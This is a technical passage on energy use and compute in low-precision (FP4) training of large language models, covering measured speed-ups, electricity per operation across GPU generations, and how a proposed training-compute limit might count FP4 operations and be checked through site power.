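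Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence came from cutting the precision of gradient sums in the output layer from 32 to 16 bits, and restoring 32 bits fixed it. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second, which happened at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so FP4 arithmetic was probably not sustaining it. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate sooner and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

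*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on models trained for up to a trillion tokens. The best recipe, which kept the last 15 percent of the network in BF16, ended within 1.2 percent of the BF16 loss on an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81 percent on a mixture of experts. With every layer in FP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short trials can rank them wrongly.

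The table estimates each run's compute with the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Loss gap | At higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 7×10²³ | just above 1.5%, against FP8 | 16% of linear layers, attention, input and output |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | 1 trillion | 5×10²² | under 1.2% | last 15% of network |
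| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 2×10²² | under 0.81% | last 15% of network |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | 1.9×10²⁴ | – | last 15%, attention, some projections, input |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | 6.6×10²⁴ | under 0.4%, against BF16 copies | last 15%, attention, some projections, input |

Both Nemotron runs used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues propose banning training, so FP4 already works at that scale. It is less tested at the frontier, since Ultra used about 1/75 as much compute as Grok 4. All the runs in the table also involved NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

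Other developers have been more cautious. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose expert weights are rounded to FP4 late in training, to prepare them for compact storage, but the training arithmetic on those weights stays in FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a bolder run, in which a small model was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, including the first and last layers, then in BF16 up to 6 trillion.

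### Measured speed-ups

Nobody has reached the nominal fourfold speed-up in a complete training step. On a B200, *Quartet II* (2026) measured NVFP4 training at 1.48 times the BF16 speed for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times for one with 11 billion. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on Blackwell chips for up to 160 billion tokens and recorded both speed and loss. With NVIDIA's standard software, FP4 raised the speed from 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16 to 27,600. Hu's own code reached 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed.

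*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives a smaller gain from a run that combined NVFP4 with FP8 in part of the attention calculation.

| Run | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, NVIDIA's software, NVFP4 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| Hu, same with last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| Hu, own code, MXFP4 | 1.98 | 2.11% |
| *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* | 1.11 | 2.2% |
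| *Quartet II*, 3.3 to 11 billion parameters | 1.48–1.68 | – |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | about 1.2 | – |

The shortfall arises mostly because FP4 speeds up only part of each training step. If a share *p* of the step's time in BF16 goes to multiplications that run four times as fast in FP4, the whole step speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75*p*). A speed-up of 1.6 corresponds to *p* = 0.5. The other half of the time goes to attention, normalisation, communication between chips and the layers left in BF16. FP4 training also spends time finding scaling factors and packing numbers, which BF16 training doesn't have to do, and Hu's code gains most of its advantage by merging this work with neighbouring operations.

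Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, which fits the finding in *Quartet II* that speed-ups rise with model size. Faster 4-bit arithmetic alone adds little. With *p* at 0.5, Blackwell Ultra's sixfold rate would raise the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 1.7.

If average power stays the same, electricity per run falls in proportion to training time. Lower precision then cuts electricity use by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 on a B200, and the total gain over an A100 in BF16 is a factor of 4.3 to 5.8 instead of 11.5. The true saving could be somewhat larger, because a chip that spends more time waiting for data tends to draw less power.

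### What the lost quality costs

Researchers describe the loss from low precision with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. A standard one predicts loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose that lower precision acts like a reduction in *N*. *QuEST* (2025) uses a simple version with a single multiplier for each precision:

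loss = *E* + *A* ÷ (*N* × eff)^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model can get below, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. If eff were 0.8 at 4 bits, a model with 10 billion parameters would predict as well as one with 8 billion in full precision. A developer could then compensate by using a larger model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a larger model at lower precision may be the best use of a fixed budget. In *QuEST*'s experiments, 4-bit models gave a better trade-off between size and loss than models at any higher precision.

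*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found large deviations from the 2024 law at very low precision. Its revised law implies that beyond a certain amount of data, further training at low precision makes a model worse. That amount is greater for larger models and smaller scaling blocks. Training Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens produced no sign of this effect in its test scores. The theory is not yet developed enough to settle the matter, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) still calls the understanding of low-precision scaling predominantly empirical.

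One experiment can be used to roughly convert higher loss into extra electricity. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats, and the final loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4. If each percentage point of loss multiplies the required training by 1.36, closing a gap of 0.4 percent takes about 13 percent more training, and closing a gap of 1.5 percent takes almost 60 percent more.

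By that estimate, Hu's FP4 runs save less than 10 percent of the electricity of a BF16 run that reaches the same loss. A run with Ultra's loss gap of 0.4 percent and a speed-up of 1.6 times saves about 30 percent. The calculation is pessimistic and relies on one pair of runs. Test scores often hold up better than the loss, as they did for NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, and switching to BF16 near the end closes part of the gap with little extra electricity. Still, the calculation suggests that an operator who insists on full quality saves much less with FP4 than the speed-ups imply.

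### Is a 4-bit operation a whole FLOP?

Each multiply-and-add step in a Tensor Core counts as two FLOP, but in FP4 only the multiplication has 4-bit inputs. Half of the operations in an "FP4" total are therefore additions at higher precision.

An agreement can count every operation as one, whatever its format. Scher and colleagues treat 8-bit operations this way. Under such a raw count, the B200's rated energy per counted FLOP falls from 0.44 picojoules in BF16 to 0.11 in FP4. The alternative is to weight operations by length. US export controls on chips do this with a measure called total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. For the B200 it comes to 36,000 in every format:

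- BF16: 2,250 × 16
- FP8: 4,500 × 8
- FP4: 9,000 × 4

Under this weighting, an FP4 operation in a training run counts as a quarter of a BF16 operation. The B200 then uses 0.44 picojoules per 16-bit-equivalent operation at any precision, and its efficiency gain over the A100 falls back to 2.9-fold.

The raw operation count is closer than a bit-weighted count to what a training limit is meant to control. In the experiments above, a model learned nearly as much from each token in FP4 as in BF16 or FP8. A bit-weighted limit would count an FP4 operation as a quarter of a BF16 operation, so it would let developers using FP4 train more capable models than those using BF16. For example, Nemotron 3 Super, at about 1.9×10²⁴ raw FLOP, would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. On a bit-weighted count, it would fall below that limit if more than about 63 percent of its operations ran in FP4.

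The choice also changes how much electricity a run at the limit uses. The estimates below are for a run with 85 percent of its operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16. A value of 1 is the electricity used by a BF16 run at the same limit on the same chips.

| Counting rule | Operations allowed | Electricity at rated speeds | Electricity with a measured speed-up of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
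| Bit-weighted | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Under a limit on raw operations, the largest legal run needs less electricity at low precision, so a run just above the limit is harder to notice. Under a bit-weighted limit, the FP4 run needs as much electricity as the BF16 run at rated speeds, and more in practice. Bit weighting would also make it easier, at least on paper, to convert megawatt-hours into operations, because a B200's rated conversion factor is the same in every format. With a raw count, the same megawatt-hours could correspond to up to four times as many operations at low precision according to the ratings, or up to about twice as many at the speed-ups measured so far.

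Bit weighting suits limits on hardware better, because a chip's counted capacity should not depend on which precision an inspector uses to measure its speed. By total processing performance, a B200 equals 2.3 H100s, so seven B200s fit within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared facilities. If the agreement compared the B200's FP4 speed with the H100's 16-bit speed, one B200 would count as 9.1 H100s and only one would fit. Seven B200s, like 16 H100s, would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16. With a speed-up of 1.6 from FP4, the B200s would need about three years.

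Blackwell Ultra's score on this measure varies with precision, from 40,000 in BF16 to 60,000 in FP4, so an agreement would have to specify which score counts.

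## Electricity measured in real training runs

In real training, a facility full of H100s needs about four times as much electricity for each useful operation as the chips' ratings imply. Most of the difference comes from chips running well below their peak speed. The rest goes to other parts of the server and to the building, although servers draw less than their rated power, which makes up for some of it. For a single training run:

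realised joules per FLOP = server power per chip × PUE ÷ (peak speed × MFU)

### Utilisation

Chips spend more time waiting for one another as a cluster grows. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained Llama-2 models on H100s and recorded speed and chip power. When they went from 128 to 2,048 chips with the work per chip held constant, each chip's speed fell by 37 percent but its power fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took 50 percent more chip energy.

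Dividing the work differently recovered much of the loss. When small groups of chips shared the multiplications within each layer, the 2,048 chips processed 53 percent more tokens and each drew only 30 watts more, which cut the energy per token by about 31 percent. Adding chips without adding work reduces efficiency the most. With a fixed amount of data per training step, MFU fell from 40 percent on 16 chips to less than 15 percent on 256.

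Utilisation also improves as software matures. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report tests in which 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. In BF16, MFU rose from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent in December. At constant power, the same training would use 37 percent less electricity. Full-scale runs tend to have lower MFU than such benchmarks. Meta reached 41 percent when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38 percent in a later phase with very long texts.

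### Rated and measured server power

Epoch AI multiplies the chip's TDP by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server. This factor is the ratio of a DGX H100's rated power per chip to the TDP of the H100 itself. Epoch AI used 2.03 in its Grok 4 estimate.

These factors are based on rated power, but servers draw less than that during training. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with power data that a cloud provider submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Each server held eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts.

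| Training run | Servers | Average power per server | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1 | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Llama, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 8 | 7.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 64 | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 64 | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| ResNet image classifier, large batches | 1 | 5.76 kW | 56% |
| ResNet image classifier, small batches | 1 | 4.60 kW | 45% |

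The 64-server Llama run lasted only about two minutes, so startup probably lowered its average power. No run in the table averaged more than 76 percent of the rating. Brookhaven also ran a stress test that fully loaded the GPUs and general-purpose processors at the same time, and the server drew only 8.4 kilowatts.

A server's rating has to cover all its components running at their limits, but training doesn't push every component that far. The H100s that Fernandez and colleagues measured drew 89 to 94 percent of their TDP. If the chips in the 13-billion-parameter Llama run did the same, the rest of that server drew 315 to 355 watts per chip, compared with 575 in the ratings. The measurements come from different clusters, but they suggest that most of the gap between rated and measured power comes from the equipment around the accelerators. The server multiplier in practice would then be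 about 1.5.

Newkirk and colleagues found that power draw during language-model training follows a square wave, dropping whenever chips wait for one another, save the model's weights or load new data. Power draw stayed flat when training image classifiers.

A chip's power draw also depends on the model it is training. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured B200s and B300s, the latter being the version of Blackwell Ultra used in eight-chip servers. Both chips drew 92 to 97 percent of their TDP on a large vision transformer, which performs a few very large matrix multiplications. On ResNet-50, which performs many small operations, the B200 drew 58 percent of its TDP and the B300 drew 46 percent. Large language models are closer to the vision transformer in this respect.

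Using rated power can therefore lead to large errors. For a hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 H100s, Newkirk and colleagues calculate 49 gigawatt-hours with their power model and 68 with the servers' rated power. The largest run in their data used 512 chips and lasted under an hour, so frontier clusters may behave differently.

### Idle time and restarts

Published MFU figures are often measured while training is running smoothly. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, ran 60 training steps at a time and discarded the first ten. Over weeks of training, chips and network links fail, and the operator has to restart from the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. An MFU calculated from all the chip-hours of a run, like the one for Grok 4, already accounts for this lost time.

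Servers use far more electricity repeating lost work than waiting. Newkirk and colleagues report that an idle H100 server draws 1.8 kilowatts, 23 percent of what the busiest one drew in training. If a run loses a tenth of its time, its electricity use rises by less than 3 percent if the servers sit idle and by 11 percent if they spend that time repeating lost work.

New hardware tends to fail more often. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper links inside GB200 racks were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on those racks. They expected the problems to ease as operators gained experience.

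### Power conversion and cooling

Conversion losses and cooling make up the overhead in PUE. According to Epoch AI, which cites a US government-commissioned survey, specialised AI sites averaged a PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for American data centres as a whole.

Fans inside a server count as computing equipment in PUE calculations. Liquid cooling greatly reduces the need for those fans but adds pumps outside the server, so it can reduce a site's total electricity use while raising its PUE.

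The ratio of a data centre's total power to its computing power (PUE) is higher at peak capacity than in average use, because cooling has to cope with the hottest day of the year. Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment and 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity, a ratio of 1.30. Epoch puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

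### From the peak figure to the meter

The estimate below uses the 974 watts per chip of the 13-billion-parameter Llama run, an MFU of 40 percent and a PUE of 1.14.

| H100 in BF16 | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|
| Chip at rated power and peak speed | 0.71 |
| Whole server at measured power and peak speed | 0.98 |
| Same, at 40% MFU | 2.5 |
| Same, with cooling and conversion losses | 2.8 |

The last figure would be 3.7 with the server's rated power, or 2.1 with measured power and an MFU of 54 percent. At 2.8 picojoules per FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 780 megawatt-hours, less than the 900 calculated earlier from Epoch's factors for Grok 4.

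Estimates of the electricity used in the same training run can differ widely. Patel and Nishball estimate that training Llama 3 405B takes 8.8 joules per token at the utility meter, or 3.6 picojoules per FLOP, which comes to 37 gigawatt-hours for 15 trillion tokens. They assume a benchmark MFU of 54 percent, and their estimate implies about 1,900 watts per chip, nearly twice what Newkirk and colleagues measured at the server. Using Meta's actual MFU of 41 percent instead raises the total to 48 gigawatt-hours. Keeping that MFU but replacing the implied power with the measured server power and a PUE of 1.14 lowers the total to 28 gigawatt-hours.

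An outside observer's estimate of operations from electricity use has the same spread, even if the observer knows the chip, model and precision.

### The same training on an A100 and an H100

The H100's rated energy per operation is 1.8 times better than the A100's. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) found almost no improvement when they trained FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, on both chips with the same decades of global weather data and the same batch sizes.

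| Chips | Time on A100s | Time on H100s | Energy on A100s | Energy on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 139.9 h | 105.3 h | 120.7 kWh | 115.6 kWh |
| 16 | 43.3 h | 32.3 h | 144.9 kWh | 145.3 kWh |
| 32 | 28.4 h | 20.7 h | 175.7 kWh | 174.3 kWh |

Four H100s finished in a quarter less time than four A100s and used 4 percent less energy. That saving may not be real, because energy use varied by about 4 percent when Huber and colleagues ran another configuration three times. The A100 totals also include energy used by the servers' main memory, which the H100 servers could not meter.

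The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak BF16 speed, but here it was only 1.33 times as fast. Average power, including the general-purpose processors, was 275 watts per H100 and 216 per A100, or 1.27 times as much, so the two chips used nearly the same energy for the same training. Both ran far below their rated power, so arithmetic speed probably didn't limit the training. Huber and colleagues suspect that loading data played a major part. Each training example is a map of the whole atmosphere with 20 variables, and an A100 could hold only four at a time. When data arrives slowly, a chip with faster arithmetic trains only slightly faster but still draws more power.

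Language models put much less strain on data loading. A token is a few bytes of text, and a model the size of GPT-3 performs about a trillion operations on it. The limits are mostly communication between chips and access to memory, which have improved more slowly than arithmetic. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, MFU for the same Llama training fell from 60 percent on A100s to 41 percent on H100s, though the H100 was still 2.2 times as fast. If both chips drew the same share of their rated power, the H100 used 19 percent less energy per operation based on chip ratings, or 28 percent less based on whole-server ratings.

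In *Performance and Power*, John, Nassyr and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage in speed when they trained an 800-million-parameter language model on several accelerators. The fastest was the GH200, which combines an H100-class chip and a general-purpose processor in a single package. It processed 2.45 times as many tokens per second as an A100. If both ran at their rated power, the GH200 would use 29 percent less energy per token. The most efficient device, however, was an H100 card limited to 350 watts. It processed up to 25 percent more tokens per watt-hour than the others, including GH200s that were twice as fast.

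The saving grows as software makes better use of the hardware. If the H100's MFU reaches 54 percent, as it did in the GPT-3 benchmark, and the A100's stays at 60 percent, the H100 uses about 39 percent less energy per operation, based on the chip ratings. The two MFU figures come from different models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a new generation delivers its rated saving only after a year or two of software work.

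### Blackwell in training

Few metered comparisons of H100s and Blackwell chips in large-scale language-model training have been published. NVIDIA advertises a fourfold training speed-up for the GB200 over the H100, based on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and about 32,800 chips of each type. Given the GB200's higher rated power per chip, this would reduce training energy by a factor of 2.3. Lower precision may account for part of this reduction, as with NVIDIA's projection for the B200.

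Blackwell chips so far seem to achieve about the same utilisation as H100s. Hu recorded 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16 with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is an MFU of about 40 percent if the chips had a B200's peak rating. At that utilisation, the B200 would keep most of its 1.6-fold rated advantage over the H100.

The comparison between the B200 and B300 shows how much results can differ from the chips' ratings. Zand and colleagues kept all input data in the chips' own memory, so slow data loading could not have affected the results. The B300 trained the large vision transformer 16 percent faster than the B200 and used about 7 percent less energy per image, calculated from its speed and power draw. When training ResNet-50, it ran at a third of the B200's speed and used 2.6 times as much energy per image.

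Zand and colleagues give two possible explanations. The general-purpose processor may take too long to start each of the many small operations, or NVIDIA's software library may not yet be tuned for the B300. Their data don't show which is right. The problem extends beyond image classifiers. A weather model built as a transformer ran eight times slower on the B300 than on the B200. The power figures come from single runs and from only one of the eight chips in each server. Runs can vary by 2 to 4 percent, far less than the differences on these models.

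| Training task | Older and newer chip | Speed of newer chip | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, four chips (Huber and colleagues) | A100, H100 | 1.33× | 4% less |
| Llama (Fernandez and colleagues) | A100, H100 | 2.2× | 19–28% less, at rated power |
| 800-million-parameter model (John and colleagues) | A100, GH200 | 2.45× | 29% less, at rated power |
| Vision transformer (Zand and colleagues) | B200, B300 | 1.16× | 7% less |
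| ResNet-50 (Zand and colleagues) | B200, B300 | 0.34× | 160% more |

### Generating text, and why it matters for training

Developers increasingly follow the main training phase with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model generates these attempts the same way it answers users' queries, so measurements of inference (running a finished model) apply to this part of training.

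In the largest comparison, *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on H100s and B200s. They compared the two chips at equal response times, using the most energy-efficient set-up for each, and counted only the GPUs' energy.

| Task | Comparisons won by the B200 | Median energy saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 63 of 72 (88%) | 35% | 53% more to 82% less |
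| Images from text | 18 of 21 (86%) | 15% | 4% more to 23% less |
| Video from text | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4% | 6% more to 8% less |

A median energy saving of 35 percent for text corresponds to a factor of 1.5, close to the B200's rated advantage in BF16. The notable exceptions for text came when each token had to appear within 50 milliseconds. Under that limit, spreading a model over several H100s sometimes used less energy than running it on fewer B200s. Reinforcement learning has no reader waiting for each token, so it can process many answers at once, the condition in which the B200 does best.

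Memory explains much of the difference. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's active weights, and it can spread the energy of reading them over the whole batch of answers it is writing at the time. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Long answers take up memory and keep batches small, so a chip with more memory has an advantage. The 82 percent saving came from a 235-billion-parameter model solving problems with long chains of reasoning.

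The H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, shows the same effect. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the H200 used 16 to 39 percent less energy per token than the H100 on small Llama models, though the H200 tested was also a different, plug-in version. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the H200 was only 13 percent faster in language-model training when both chips were limited to 700 watts.

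Projected energy savings for inference are larger than the measured savings. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects that a B200 running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model will produce 2.8 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the next generation, Vera Rubin, delivers 5.4 times the GB200's inference performance per megawatt, based on early engineering samples running one model.

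Generation takes much more energy per operation than the main training phase. On a B200, Chung and colleagues measured 0.312 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B when it solved problems. Writing a token takes about two operations for each of the model's 32 billion parameters, which gives 4.9 picojoules per FLOP for the chip alone. That is 11 times the B200's rated figure, and over four times what the chip would use in ordinary training at 40 percent MFU. Across all models, problem solving also produced long responses of about 7,000 tokens, which used 25 times as much energy as a reply in conversation.

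If an agreement counts these operations towards its limit, a run that reaches the limit with a lot of reinforcement learning will use more electricity than one that reaches it without any. The B200's energy savings offset only part of the increase.

### Kilowatts per H100-equivalent at real sites

Epoch AI's data on individual sites allow a check at a much larger scale. Dividing the power of a site's computing equipment by its H100-equivalents gives the power per unit of computing speed. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), and the rest come from its directory.

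| Site | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI, Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic, Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |

By the same measure, a DGX H100 is rated at 1.28 kilowatts and a DGX B200 at 0.79. The first three sites are close to the B200's figure, as expected, since they mostly use Blackwell chips. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, and its figure is about the same as the H100's.

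Google Omaha combines several generations of Google's TPU accelerators. Epoch assigns 79 megawatts to each of its three buildings, and the differences between them are large:

- Building 1, operating since April 2024: 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.0 kilowatts each
- Building 2, since November 2024: 48,000, or 1.6 kilowatts each
- Building 3, since about June 2026: 111,000, or 0.7 kilowatts each

The third building computes 2.8 times as fast as the first for the same power. Epoch's Omaha figures count 8-bit operations, so part of the gain may come from newer TPUs being better at low precision.

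These ratios are weaker evidence than a meter reading. Epoch estimates a site's power largely from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its computing speed partly from the efficiency of the chips Epoch believes are inside. The ratios therefore partly reflect the chip makers' ratings. They also describe capacity rather than actual use. If Colossus 2 draws 70 percent of its capacity on average, in the middle of Epoch's range, and trains at 40 percent MFU with a PUE of 1.14, it uses about 1.7 picojoules per FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 480 megawatt-hours, compared with 780 on H100s.

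## Whether lower energy per operation offsets higher power per chip

For a training run of a given size and length, lower energy per operation more than offsets higher power per chip. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 87 megawatts on A100s and 26 megawatts on B200s, even though NVIDIA rates a B200 server for more than twice as much power per chip as an A100 server. Total power rises if the operator buys as many new chips as it had old ones, or if its training runs grow faster than chip efficiency improves. Training runs at the leading AI companies have grown faster than efficiency, and the power needed for the largest ones has roughly doubled every year.

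### One run on three generations of chips

To finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a site has to average 1.16×10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. At an MFU of 40 percent, its chips need a combined peak speed of about 2.9×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. One H100 provides 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so the operator needs about 29,300 of them. At 1,275 watts of rated server power per H100, the servers total 37 megawatts, and a PUE of 1.15 raises the site's total to 43 megawatts. Over 100 days, the site uses 103 gigawatt-hours.

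The table repeats the calculation for the other chips and formats. All the figures are estimates based on NVIDIA's ratings.

| Chip and format | Chips | Site power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 92,700 | 87 MW | 208 GWh |
| H100, BF16 | 29,300 | 43 MW | 103 GWh |
| H100, FP8 (nominal) | 14,600 | 21 MW | 51 GWh |
| B200, BF16 | 12,900 | 26 MW | 63 GWh |
| B200, FP8 (nominal) | 6,400 | 13 MW | 32 GWh |
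| B200, FP4 (nominal) | 3,200 | 7 MW | 16 GWh |

The nominal rows assume that the chips still reach 40 percent of a much higher peak speed, which for a B200 in FP4 would be 3,600 trillion useful FLOP/s. At a more typical measured speed-up of 1.6 over BF16, the chip reaches 1,440 trillion, or 16 percent of its FP4 peak. The run then needs about 8,000 chips and 17 megawatts, so the 7 megawatts in the last row is a lower limit that no published training method has come near.

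Newkirk and colleagues found that the busiest H100 servers drew 76 percent of their rated power. At that level, the H100 site averages 33 megawatts instead of 43. Few comparable measurements exist for large clusters of A100s or B200s, so rated power is the fairer basis for comparing generations.

The H100 estimate is 1,466 watts per chip, including cooling. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, gives about 1,500 watts for large clusters and cites xAI's Memphis site, which drew 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. The B200 estimate is 2,056 watts. Epoch AI calculates 262 megawatts for a cluster of 131,072 B200s that Oracle planned, or 2,002 watts per chip. The B200 match is weaker evidence for the estimate than the H100 match, because Epoch also started from the chips' ratings.

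The same method applies to past runs. The durations below come from EPRI, and some are based on unofficial reports. The compute figures and the power figures in the last column come from Epoch AI. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s, while Meta and xAI used H100s for the other two models.

| Model | Compute | Duration | Power by this method | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 90–100 days | 18–20 MW | 19 MW |
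| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 90 days | 18 MW | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP | about 120 days | 125 MW | 110 MW |

The estimates agree to within about 20 percent. Epoch based its estimates on the hardware developers disclosed, without meter readings, so the comparison mainly confirms that assuming 40 percent MFU gives realistic chip counts.

### Why the chip's wattage cancels out

Let *C* be the compute of the run, *T* its duration, *s* the peak speed of one chip, *u* the MFU, *w* the server power per chip and *p* the PUE. The operator needs enough chips to do *C* operations in time *T*:

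chips = *C* ÷ (*s* × *u* × *T*)

Multiplying by the power per chip and the PUE gives the power of the site:

site power = chips × *w* × *p* = (*C* ÷ *T*) × (*w* ÷ *s*) × (*p* ÷ *u*)

The chip's power and speed affect the site's total power only through the ratio *w* ÷ *s*, the server's energy per FLOP at peak speed. If a new chip draws twice as much power and runs twice as fast, the operator needs half as many chips and the site draws the same power as before. Total power therefore depends on the compute, the duration, the energy per FLOP and the overheads, and estimating it from a chip's wattage also requires the chip's speed.

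From the A100 to the B200, server power per chip rose 2.2-fold and speed per chip rose 7.2-fold, so the power a site needs for the same total speed fell by a factor of 3.3. A server would have to draw 5.9 kilowatts per B200 to cancel this gain, but NVIDIA rates it at 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

Newer chips do not always lower a run's power draw. DGX B300 servers are no faster than the DGX B200 in BF16, so the example run would still need 12,900 chips, and the site would draw 27 to 28 megawatts instead of 26.

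The derivation assumes the same MFU for every chip. Fernandez and colleagues measured 60 percent on A100s and 41 percent on H100s. At those rates, the example run would draw 58 megawatts on A100s and 42 on H100s, a saving of 28 percent instead of half. But newer chips also allow smaller clusters, which lose less time to communication, so an operator should find it easier to keep 12,900 B200s busy than 92,700 A100s.

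Very small runs are an exception, because operators buy whole servers. A run of 10²² FLOP in 100 days needs 1.3 B200s, but a DGX B200 holds eight.

### Other sizes, utilisation rates and speed-ups

Site power is proportional to compute, so the example scales directly. Each run below lasts 100 days at 40 percent MFU.

| Compute | A100 | H100 | B200, BF16 | B200, FP4 with a speed-up of 1.6 | B200, FP4 (nominal) |
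|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.87 MW | 0.43 MW | 0.26 MW | 0.17 MW | 0.07 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.7 MW | 4.3 MW | 2.6 MW | 1.7 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 87 MW | 43 MW | 26 MW | 17 MW | 7 MW |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 433 MW | 214 MW | 132 MW | 83 MW | 33 MW |

Power differs 500-fold between the top and bottom rows, while moving from A100s in BF16 to B200s with realistic FP4 training changes it about fivefold.

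The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A 100-day run at that limit needs about 930 A100s, 290 H100s or 130 B200s. Over the same period, one megawatt can power 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP of BF16 training on A100s, 2.3×10²⁴ on H100s and 3.8×10²⁴ on B200s, so a one-megawatt site could break the limit with any of these chips.

The bottom row is for a training run the size of Grok 4's. On H100s, the method gives 515 gigawatt-hours for this run, well above Epoch's estimate of 310. Using the 57 percent MFU implied by xAI's chip-hours lowers the figure to 361. Most of the remaining difference arises because Epoch used average power, while the example uses rated power.

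Utilisation can matter as much as a chip generation. EPRI reports that training runs typically reach 30 to 40 percent utilisation, while NVIDIA's software has exceeded 50 percent in benchmarks. The table gives the power of the 10²⁶ FLOP run at three utilisation rates.

| Chip and format | 30% MFU | 40% MFU | 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 116 MW | 87 MW | 69 MW |
| H100, BF16 | 57 MW | 43 MW | 34 MW |
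| B200, BF16 | 35 MW | 26 MW | 21 MW |
| B200, FP4 with a speed-up of 1.6 | 22 MW | 17 MW | 13 MW |

An operator that runs its H100s at 50 percent of peak throughput needs about the same power as one that runs its B200s at 30 percent. Chips draw somewhat less power when they spend more time waiting, so the real differences between the columns are probably a little smaller.

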